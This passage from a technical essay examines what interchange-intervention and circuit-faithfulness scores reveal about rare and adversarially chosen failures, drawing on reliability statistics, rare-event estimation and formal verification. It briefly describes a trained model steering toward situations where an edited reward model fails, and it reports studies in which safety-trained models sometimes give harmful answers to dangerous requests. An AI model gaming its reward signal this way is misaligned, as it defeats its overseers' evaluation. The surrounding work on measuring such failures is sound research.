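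Suppose 100 candidate alignments all have a true IIA of 95 percent, and a researcher scores each on its own 1,000 fresh pairs. The best score will average about 96.7 percent by luck alone. The exact interval around 96.7 percent runs from 95.4 to 97.7 percent, which excludes the true value of 95 percent. If the candidates are all scored on the same pairs, their scores tend to err in the same direction, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

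Asiaee recommends either correcting for the number of candidates or stating that the interval is optimistic. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of candidates. For 100 candidates and 1,000 pairs, it modestly widens the Hoeffding half-width, from 4.3 to 6.4 points. Another option is to pick the best candidate on one set of pairs and rescore it on another.

A researcher who checks the interval as samples accumulate, and stops as soon as it lies above a target, will conclude too often that the true value exceeds the target. A 95 percent interval has a 5 percent chance of excluding the true value when it is computed once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If it is computed at ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true value is about 19 percent, and the chance approaches 100 percent if checking continues indefinitely.

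### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* is the most complete attempt to deal with these problems for interchange interventions and related tests. Its starting point is to write the reported score as an expectation,

θ = E[ Y(X, I) ], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π.

D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is any score between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 when the two outputs disagree, then θ is the failure rate and 1 − θ is the IIA. Asiaee wants researchers to declare D and Π before they report anything, because θ has no definite value without them.

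To allow for repeated checking, the researcher replaces the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence, which has one interval for each sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these intervals contain θ. The simplest version divides the permitted error probability δ among the sample sizes, using Hoeffding's interval with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) in place of δ at sample size n. These shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The researcher can then check the result after every test and stop whenever it seems good enough. At n = 1,000, the half-width is 9.5 points, compared with the ordinary interval's 4.3.

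A second construction recovers most of that loss by imagining a gambler. For each candidate value m of the average, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, test by test, that the true average is not m. After n tests the gambler's capital is

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) · (1 + λ₂(Y₂ − m)) · … · (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)),

where each stake λ depends only on earlier results. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So at δ = 0.05 the researcher can rule out any m against which the gambler has turned one unit into 20. This works quickly when results hardly vary, as they do near an IIA of 99 percent, because almost every test then adds to the capital.

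Asiaee also lets researchers look for failures without distorting the average. They draw a fraction α of the interventions from any distribution, which may depend on earlier results, and the rest from Π. They then weight each score by the probability of that intervention under Π divided by its probability under the mixture. Suppose that 1 percent of interventions under Π are of a kind that always fails, and no others fail. If α = 0.3 and that whole fraction is drawn from the failing kind, failures make up 30.7 percent of the sample on average. Each failure has weight 0.01/0.307, so the weighted failure rate is still 1 percent on average. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which limits how much any single result can affect the average.

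#### Results on handwritten digits

Asiaee tried this first on a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with over 98 percent accuracy. The simple models were not hand-written algorithms but reduced versions of the network itself, which kept some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each test took two images and swapped each retained unit's activation with probability p. These are the results for reduced networks that kept 256 units, with sample counts for certifying, at 95 percent confidence, that the IIA is at least 0.90 when p = 0.1:

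| How the network was reduced | IIA at p = 0.1 | Tests needed, Hoeffding | Tests needed, betting | IIA at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 | 0.689 |
| Merging units with fitted linear maps | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 | 0.559 |
| Removing units at random | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 | 0.521 |

Betting cut the number of tests by a factor of 13 to 18 here. For a threshold of 0.95, the best network needed 252 tests instead of 6,888, and the network with merged units needed 342 instead of 9,849. A fourth method, which set units to zero, never reached a threshold. It scored about 0.10 at p = 0.5, no better than guessing among ten digits.

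The count of 64 tests is close to the minimum. Asiaee caps the stakes at one half, so each agreement multiplies the capital against a failure rate of 10 percent by at most 1.05, and reaching 20 takes at least 62 agreements in a row. Comparing the full network with itself also took 64 tests. He also lists a threshold of 0.99 but reports sample counts only for 0.90 and 0.95. By the same arithmetic, certifying 0.99 would take at least 601 tests with betting and about 139,000 with the Hoeffding sequence, even if every test succeeded.

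For anyone reading a published IIA, the most important result is in the first row of the table, where the same reduced network scores 0.990 at p = 0.1 and 0.689 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1, the test replaces about 26 of the 256 retained activations with activations from a different image. At p = 0.5, it replaces about 128, or half. More samples at p = 0.1 would estimate the 0.990 more precisely but would not show how the network scores at p = 0.5. At p = 0.5, none of the reduced networks in the main comparison reached 0.90.

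The score also depended on how agreement was defined. Asiaee scored one model by whether the predicted digit matched and by two measures of distance between the outputs. The intervals for all three measures overlapped at p = 0.2 and below. At p = 0.5, matching digits gave 0.674 and a distance between the output probabilities gave 0.578, and their intervals did not overlap.

In a comparison over five random seeds, a sampler that learned from past failures needed a higher median number of tests than ordinary random sampling. To show that a poor model's IIA was below 0.70, random sampling needed a median of 88 tests and the learning sampler needed 118. To certify a borderline model at 0.90, the medians were 1,217 and 3,800. The learning sampler needed fewer tests on three of the five seeds in the first task, but such a small experiment gives little reason to expect it to save tests.

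#### Results on GPT-2 Small

The second experiment tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads (components that move information between words) in GPT-2 Small on the same task, identifying the indirect object. Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the circuit's activations from the clean prompt, and scored the circuit by the fraction of the model's preference for the correct name that came back, rather than by IIA.

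Every circuit had an average recovery between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 samples, the half-width of the confidence interval was 0.070 with Hoeffding and about 0.005 with betting. With betting, the 13-head circuit needed 102 samples to certify an average recovery of at least 0.90 and 357 to certify 0.95. With Hoeffding, it needed 1,875 samples for 0.90 and did not reach 0.95 within 2,000. The 3-head circuit needed 110 samples for 0.90 and 840 for 0.95 with betting.

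Asiaee also checked that the intervals remain valid when someone looks at the results before the evaluation ends. In 500 simulated evaluations with a check after every ten tests, the 95 percent betting intervals contained the true value 96.6 percent of the time. The Hoeffding intervals always contained it, which confirms that they are wider than necessary.

These results are a good reason to make betting intervals the default for published scores. They require a few hundred tests, and researchers already run thousands. But they certify only the estimate, and Asiaee says explicitly that the method does not address whether the simple model captures the network's causal structure. Applied to new sentences with familiar names, it would have certified an IIA above 99 percent for Sutter and colleagues' random networks, which cannot do the task.

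## What does 95 or 99 percent say about rare inputs?

Without sampling error, an IIA of 99 percent means that 1 percent of cases fail, but those failures may be spread over every kind of input or may all be of one kind. The average limits the failure rate for any one kind of input, but the limit is very weak for rare kinds.

### How often a small group can fail

Take any group of cases with probability p under the evaluation distribution, such as all pairs whose base sentence mentions a necklace. Let ε_G be the failure rate inside the group and ε_R the failure rate in the rest. Then

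ε = p·ε_G + (1 − p)·ε_R.

The second term can't be negative, so p·ε_G is at most ε. No failure rate exceeds 1 either, which gives

ε_G ≤ min(1, ε/p).

The average alone gives no tighter limit, because a network reaches this one when as many of its failures as possible fall inside the group.

| Group's share of all cases | Highest possible failure rate at 95% | Highest possible failure rate at 99% |
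|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

With an overall IIA of 99 percent, a group that makes up 5 percent of cases could fail up to 20 percent of the time, and a group that makes up 1 percent or less could fail every time. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1 percent in a group that makes up one case in 1,000, the overall IIA would have to be at least 99.999 percent.

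The groups can't all reach these limits at once, since failures in every group count toward the same ε. If a researcher divides the cases into 100 equal groups and the IIA is 99 percent, one group can fail completely only if the other 99 never fail. At most ten groups can have a failure rate of 10 percent or more.

Chance agreement weakens the limit further. On a yes-or-no task, a network whose answers are unrelated to the hypothesised algorithm will still agree with it about half the time. At 99 percent accuracy, the algorithm could therefore fail to describe the network on 2 percent of cases, and at 95 percent accuracy, on 10 percent.

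An average can hide poor agreement on the inputs that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores a circuit's agreement with the full model separately on prompts the model answers correctly and prompts it gets wrong. If a model errs on 2 percent of prompts, a circuit can match it on 99 percent of all prompts while matching only half of its errors. The fewer errors a model makes, the less the overall score depends on whether the circuit matches them.

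### From failing pairs to bad inputs

IIA counts pairs, but people usually want to know about inputs. Suppose a fraction q of inputs are bad, in the sense that every pair containing one fails, whether it is the base or the source. A random pair avoids them with probability (1 − q)², so

ε = 1 − (1 − q)², and therefore q = 1 − √(1 − ε).

For small ε, this is close to ε/2, because each pair has two chances to include a bad input. A score of 99 percent allows about 0.5 percent of inputs to be bad, or 50 out of 10,000. A score of 95 percent allows about 2.5 percent, or 253 out of 10,000.

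The conversion depends on how the failures arise:

| Which pairs fail | Bad inputs allowed at 95% | Bad inputs allowed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair that contains a bad input | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Every pair whose base is bad | 5% | 1% |
| Every pair in which both inputs are bad | 22% | 10% |

The last row describes a fault that appears only when two unusual inputs are paired. One input in ten can then be involved in failures even though 99 percent of pairs succeed. The published average doesn't distinguish between the three rows, but a researcher with the raw results can calculate the failure rate for each base and each source separately to see whether a few inputs cause most of the failures.

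### Three million clean trials

Now suppose that a researcher runs n independent trials and all of them succeed. The failure rate may still be above zero. If it is ε, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for ε gives

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n trials with no failures, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). A thousand such trials support a claim of at most three failures in 1,000. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

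A perfect score on an ordinary sample is weak evidence about rare failures. If one case in 10,000 is of a kind that always fails, a sample of 1,000 will contain no such case about 90 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and pairs that share inputs are not.

A Bayesian calculation gives a similarly sobering answer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under one way of modelling such ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

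t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has a 50 percent chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. If we count trials instead of hours, the same formula gives a network that has passed all of its first 1,000 trials only about a 0.1 percent chance of passing all of the next million.

An observer with a favourable prior opinion can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the strength comes from that opinion. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

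A good record for the method doesn't help much either. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92 percent. The same would hold for a technique for finding alignments that had worked on ten networks, and few techniques have a record anyone could check.

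### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. A common requirement for critical equipment in civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This limit isn't excessive because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

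Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to confirm such a rate by testing. They considered a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. If the system reads ten inputs a second, it can fail on at most about three inputs in 10¹⁵ to meet that rate.

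Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the falling failure rates of six programs to estimate when each would reach the target. Finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between about 40,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Rare bugs can also be numerous. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

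Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input but can be tested quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a month, 16 days of testing would be enough. Interchange tests are closer to this case than to flight control, because a researcher can run them as fast as the hardware allows. For example, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through small language models for each of eight input distributions. If that many independent interchange tests all succeeded, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in a billion. Researchers who work with small networks can therefore run enough tests to support a one-in-a-million claim about the evaluation distribution, although they usually stop at a few thousand pairs.

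In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that much longer tests have become feasible, but warn that the equipment that runs the tests and the procedure that judges the answers then limit what anyone can conclude. In an interchange test, the equipment is the code that swaps the activations, and the judging procedure is the code for the hypothesised algorithm. A bug that wrongly records a success on one pair in 100,000 would undermine a claimed failure rate of one in a million, however many pairs the researcher runs.

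They also point out that their earlier paper sets no fixed limit on what testing can show, although other writers often credit it with one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They think the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

### Three circuits and their worst pairs

Circuit researchers usually average too. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), for instance, defines a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour, as an expected value over examples. In the same year, however, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched a million pairs for each of three published circuits to find where the circuit and the model differed most.

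The circuits cover three tasks:

- **Indirect object:** GPT-2 Small names the person who receives something.
- **Greater-than:** GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.
- **Docstring:** a four-layer model names the next parameter to describe in the documentation of a Python function.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran a circuit on a base input by keeping the circuit's own signals and replacing all others with signals from a source input, which is a kind of interchange intervention. They compared the circuit's and the full model's probabilities for each possible next word using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit.

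The results below come from a million independently drawn pairs per circuit, matched as in the datasets first used to test the circuits. In the indirect-object task, for example, base and source have the same place and object.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
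| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |

The largest divergence for the indirect-object circuit is 15 times the mean. The inputs that produce such large divergences are ordinary sentences. In the worst of the ten listed examples, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model correctly predicts "Stephen", but the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". The circuit makes the same error in all ten examples, naming the giver when the full model names the right person.

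Seven of these ten sentences involve a kiss or a necklace, although the dataset uses eight objects equally often. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but respond to romantic objects. When they grouped all the pairs by object, the high percentiles varied considerably, with kisses and necklaces among the worst. But two of the ten sentences involve a basketball, and other objects sometimes do badly too, so romance is at best part of the explanation.

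Kisses and necklaces also appear in a quarter of the sentences, so the affected group isn't rare. With an IIA of 99 percent, that group could still have a failure rate of 4 percent if all the failures fell within it.

The greater-than circuit is much more reliable. In its ten worst cases, its most likely answer is still a valid year. After 1520, for instance, the model's most likely answer is 1530 and the circuit's is 1521. Those ten cases contain only five different pairs, which suggests that the million draws covered much of what this sentence template can produce. For this circuit, the observed maximum is probably close to the true worst case for the template.

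In their main experiment, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any source to be paired with any base. The mean divergences rose to between 2.09 and 5.15, and the maxima to between 5.31 and 14.64. Some of these figures seem doubtful. One indirect-object pair has a divergence of 13.50, yet in the output scores printed beside it, the circuit and the model both give the same name a higher score by a clear margin, which should produce a far smaller divergence.

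In seven of the ten worst docstring pairs, the source was the same function, which has a parameter called "file". Each time, the circuit answered "file", a word that doesn't occur in the base. An average over pairs would not have shown that one bad source among 1,000 accounted for most of the ten worst pairs.

They also worked out how many independent pairs it takes to put an upper limit on a percentile. The largest divergence among 59 pairs has a 95 percent chance of exceeding the true 95th percentile. This is the rule of three again, since 3/59 is about 5 percent. With 1,282 pairs, a researcher can get a tighter limit at the same confidence by using the sample's 96th percentile instead of its maximum.

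Later papers have repeated the warning more than they have used the method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites their result and notes that an aggregate score can hide failures on individual inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) adds that success on an individual input is also weak evidence, because a circuit may compute a very different function from the model and happen to give the same value on that input.

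### Estimating failures that no sample contains

If failures are too rare to turn up in a sample, a researcher can try to estimate their probability indirectly. Wu and Hilton posed the general problem of estimating the probability that a model's output has some yes-or-no property, given a precisely specified input distribution, when that property is too rare to observe in samples. They didn't study interchange interventions, but their problem includes this case if we treat the network and the algorithm as a single model and take the property to be that the two disagree after the swap.

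They tested language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was that a particular token was the model's top choice, and they picked tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They knew the true probabilities from the 4.3 billion runs. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs, so simple sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

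Their first approach was importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event more common and then reweights the results, as Asiaee does.

Wu and Hilton built q in two ways. The first method used the model's gradients to favour tokens that raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The second took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find tokens that raise the score in combination. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

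The second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any inputs that trigger the event, whereas importance sampling needs at least some. In its main version, the researcher records the model's final activations on n inputs and splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial activations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 inputs. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token.

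In their experiments, importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat simple sampling. They remain interested in extrapolation because searching for inputs that produce a rare output is sometimes hopeless. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a given output, but treating the hash as random would still give a good estimate of that output's probability.

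To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. They made this adjustment because many estimates were exactly zero, for which their error measure is undefined. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with an error measure that accepts zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, most of all for those tokens.

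They also proposed a third method, which breaks a rare event into stages that are each common enough to measure by sampling. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, with one case in ten passing each stage. Their version moves through activations instead of inputs. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was more accurate than activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal on the two-layer model. Activation extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it mostly overestimated.

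Both activation methods reach rare inputs by assuming something about how activations are distributed. Activation extrapolation treats uncorrelated parts of an activation as independent, though they may not be. The staged method fits a distribution to the activations, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. A fitted distribution can also assign probability to activations that no input produces.

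Butler and Finelli criticised an earlier shortcut of this kind, which assumed that separately written programs fail independently. If three such programs each fail on one input in a million, at least two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion, so engineers could claim extreme reliability from feasible tests by taking a majority vote. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli argue that an experiment can refute such an assumption at failure rates high enough to observe, but cannot confirm it at the lower rates where engineers need it.

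A network can also produce rare outputs on common inputs. Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, but IIA normally measures only the most probable answer. A swap that leaves 99 percent of the probability on the expected answer counts as a success, even though sampling would produce a different answer about once in 100 attempts.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that checking one answer per request can miss many of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most probable word. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were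 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would have needed by asking the original model repeatedly. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The reweighting works only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can, so they mixed some of the original model back in.

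Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across queries instead. For each query in a small test set, they measure the probability, however small, that the model responds with some unwanted behaviour. They then forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of queries. Let Q(n) be the value that this probability exceeds for one query in n. They assume that for large n, −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold, and they estimate that factor from the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

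For example, suppose one query in 100 reaches a probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. Shrinking it by the same factor again gives a forecast of 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2 percent, for one query in 10,000, and doing so once more gives about 1.7 percent for one in 100,000.

They tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. For forecasts of the worst query, across all their settings, 72 percent were that close and 34 percent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

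These forecasts are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and they extend to at most three orders of magnitude more queries than the test set contains. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. To apply the method to interchange tests, a researcher would have to record the probability the network gives to wrong answers after each swap, because the method can't extrapolate from a list of successes alone.

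Jones and colleagues' method also requires the worst queries to continue a trend already visible in the test set. Conventional software often lacks such trends. Littlewood and Strigini observe that its failures come from specific, unobvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. Similarly, a network that fails only on sentences containing one particular string might show no raised probability of failure on any other sentence. The ten highest values in a sample without that string would then give no evidence of the failure.

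## What does the score say about inputs chosen by an adversary?

An average over samples weights each case by how often it occurs. If a network fails only on sentences that contain one particular string, and that string almost never comes up, the failures barely affect the average. An adversary who knows the string can type it every time, which gives those sentences a weight of 1.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested base-source pairs on which the interchange test succeeds. An adversary who can choose any pair needs only one that fails, so even with a score of 99.9999 percent, the test can fail every time on the chosen pair. The score rules this out only if it is 100 percent and every possible pair was tested.

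The Boolean network with an IIA of 81.25 percent scores 25 percent if the base is random and an adversary picks the swap, because the adversary can make it fail on three of the four bases (all except (F, F)). If the adversary also picks the base, the score falls to zero.

Most attackers can choose only the input and can't overwrite activations. Only the tests that use the same input as base and source match this situation, and they are n of the n² pairs. With 10,000 inputs, they make up 0.01 percent of the score, so a network could have an IIA of 99.99 percent and still disagree with the algorithm on every input when run without swaps. This is unlikely in practice, and a separate check of ordinary accuracy would expose it. Conversely, some failing swaps create states that no input can reach, so an outside attacker can't exploit them.

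The adversary can be a model as well as a person. In an example from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, engineers edit a reward model, a network that scores another model's behaviour during training, to fit human values better. Training may then lead the other model to situations where the edit fails, because training favours whatever gets a high score.

### No errors in 20 million tries

Random testing and deliberate search can give opposite impressions of the same network. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. One network, trained on 50 million points, classified 20 million new random points without an error. By the rule of three, its error rate is probably below 1.5 in ten million.

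They then looked for errors with projected gradient descent. The search starts at a random point on a sphere, takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, moves the point back onto the sphere and repeats. Each step ends on the same sphere, so the correct answer stays the same. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from where it started, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

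A simpler network in the same study makes the reason visible. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. It classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of them lay outside that range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. On a random point, the 500 terms are all small and the wrong coefficients average out. An adversary can choose a point that lies entirely along one bad axis, where nothing compensates for the error.

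Training the network to reduce its average loss, starting from a perfect set of coefficients, lowered that loss but raised its worst-case loss. After 1,000 steps, the network was making errors again.

### The distance to the nearest failure

A theorem about Gaussian distributions explains why rare failures can be close to almost everything. Suppose that each input consists of n independent coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let μ be the probability that an input fails. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives

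P(an input lies within distance r of a failure) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For μ = 1 percent, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33. Setting r = 2.33 makes the right-hand side Φ(0), which is one half. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within 2.33 standard deviations of a failure. In 10,000 dimensions, two random inputs are about √20,000, or 141, apart.

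For a fixed failure probability, the fewest inputs lie within any given distance of a failure when all the failures lie beyond a flat boundary, for example when an input fails if its first coordinate exceeds 2.33. An input whose first coordinate is 0 then has to move 2.33 along that coordinate to fail. Random inputs are far apart because they differ in all 10,000 coordinates, but an attacker has to change only the first.

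| Failure rate | At least half of inputs have a failure within | At least 99% of inputs have a failure within |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 3.97 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 |

Cutting the failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion increases these minimum guarantees for half of the inputs by less than a factor of three. The inequality holds for any network and any definition of failure, so it would apply to interchange tests on Gaussian inputs, with the base and source treated as one longer input.

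Gilmer and colleagues prove a similar bound for their spheres. For all three kinds of network they tested, the average distance to the nearest error they could find was close to the largest the bound allows. On that task, a network's errors can be much farther away only if it makes far fewer of them.

Natural images don't follow a Gaussian distribution, but noise added to them can. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the inequality to noisy copies of a single image. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number moves the image by about 5.54. If 1 percent of the noisy copies fail, then at least half of them lie within 0.23 of a failure.

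The theorem covers the noisy copies but not the original image. For a linear classifier, the original is also exactly 0.23 from the nearest failure. Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues measured the distance for several of them, and most results were close to the linear prediction.

### Images and text

The argument is weaker for natural images because they vary much more in some directions than in others. Failures at the far end of a high-variance direction can be a long way from most images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of failures that contains 1 percent of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from an image. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7 percent, but the average distance from an image to its failures was only 1.3.

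Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched for such sets systematically. On artificial Gaussian data, where they knew the right answer, their method came within half a percentage point of it. On CIFAR-10, they found a flat boundary with about 5 percent of the images beyond it. Changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 can put only 6.3 percent of images on or past that boundary, including the 5 percent already there.

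A failure rate of 5 percent therefore doesn't imply that most photographs are near a failure. Existing image classifiers have failures close to most images, but Prescott and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the data is not the main reason. In principle, a network with the same error rate could be much safer, although they caution that it may not be possible to learn one.

Text fits the Gaussian model even less well, because words are discrete and can't be shifted by 0.23. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) gives a discrete counterpart: if an input consists of n independent blocks, an adversary can cause an error by changing on the order of √n of them, or roughly 100 in 10,000. But the words in a sentence are far from independent, and a text attacker is seldom restricted to small changes. Someone who can send a language model any prompt only needs to find one that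 causes a failure, however far it is from an ordinary sentence.

### Circuits certified for a whole neighbourhood

Researchers can make a claim about every input in a limited region and prove it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for circuits in image networks. They start from a few reference images x₁, …, xₖ and take Z to be the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from one of the reference images by more than a fixed amount. Let G be the full network, C the circuit and δ a tolerance. They define two properties:

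- A circuit is **input-robust** if |C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z, with all components outside the circuit set to fixed values, such as zero.
- A circuit is **patching-robust** if |C(xⱼ; z) − G(xⱼ)| ≤ δ for every reference image xⱼ and every z in Z. Here C(xⱼ; z) is the circuit's output on xⱼ when the components outside it take the activations that z produces.

The second property is a claim about interchange interventions in which the source can be any of infinitely many images.

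To prove such claims, Hadad and colleagues use a neural network verifier, a program that takes a network and a region of inputs and searches for a proof that no input in the region leads to a forbidden output. The verifier takes only one network, but the properties above compare two, so they combine the two into one. For input robustness, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same image. An output is forbidden if the two results differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the full network receives z and the circuit receives xⱼ, and connections copy the full network's activations into the places outside the circuit. The verifier then compares the circuit's output with the full network's known output on xⱼ.

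Both the sampling and certified versions of the search start with the whole network, consider one component at a time, and remove it if the remaining circuit still passes a test. In the sampling version, the test checks agreement on three reference images of the same class. In the certified version, the verifier must prove agreement throughout the neighbourhoods of those images. The experiments covered at least 100 batches of three images on each of four tasks, which were classifying photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and steering an aircraft along a runway (TaxiNet).

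The results for input robustness are below. Size is the average number of components per circuit, and "held" is the percentage of circuits that met the tolerance throughout the neighbourhoods.

| Task (components in the network) | Sampled: size | Sampled: held | Certified: size | Certified: held | Certified: time per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (72) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 50 minutes |
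| MNIST (31) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (48) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (8) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 3 minutes |

The sampling version took less than a third of a second per circuit on every task. Its circuits are only slightly smaller than the certified ones, so the guarantee adds more to computing time than to circuit size. Adding components doesn't necessarily make a circuit robust. For one traffic sign, a sampled circuit with 35 filters failed, while a certified one with 26 remained robust.

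The patching robustness evaluation compared certified circuits with two common methods, which set the activations of components outside the circuit to zero or to their averages.

| Task | Zero: size | Zero: held | Mean: size | Mean: held | Certified: size | Certified: held | Certified: time per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 100% | 90 minutes |
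| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 100% | 12 minutes |
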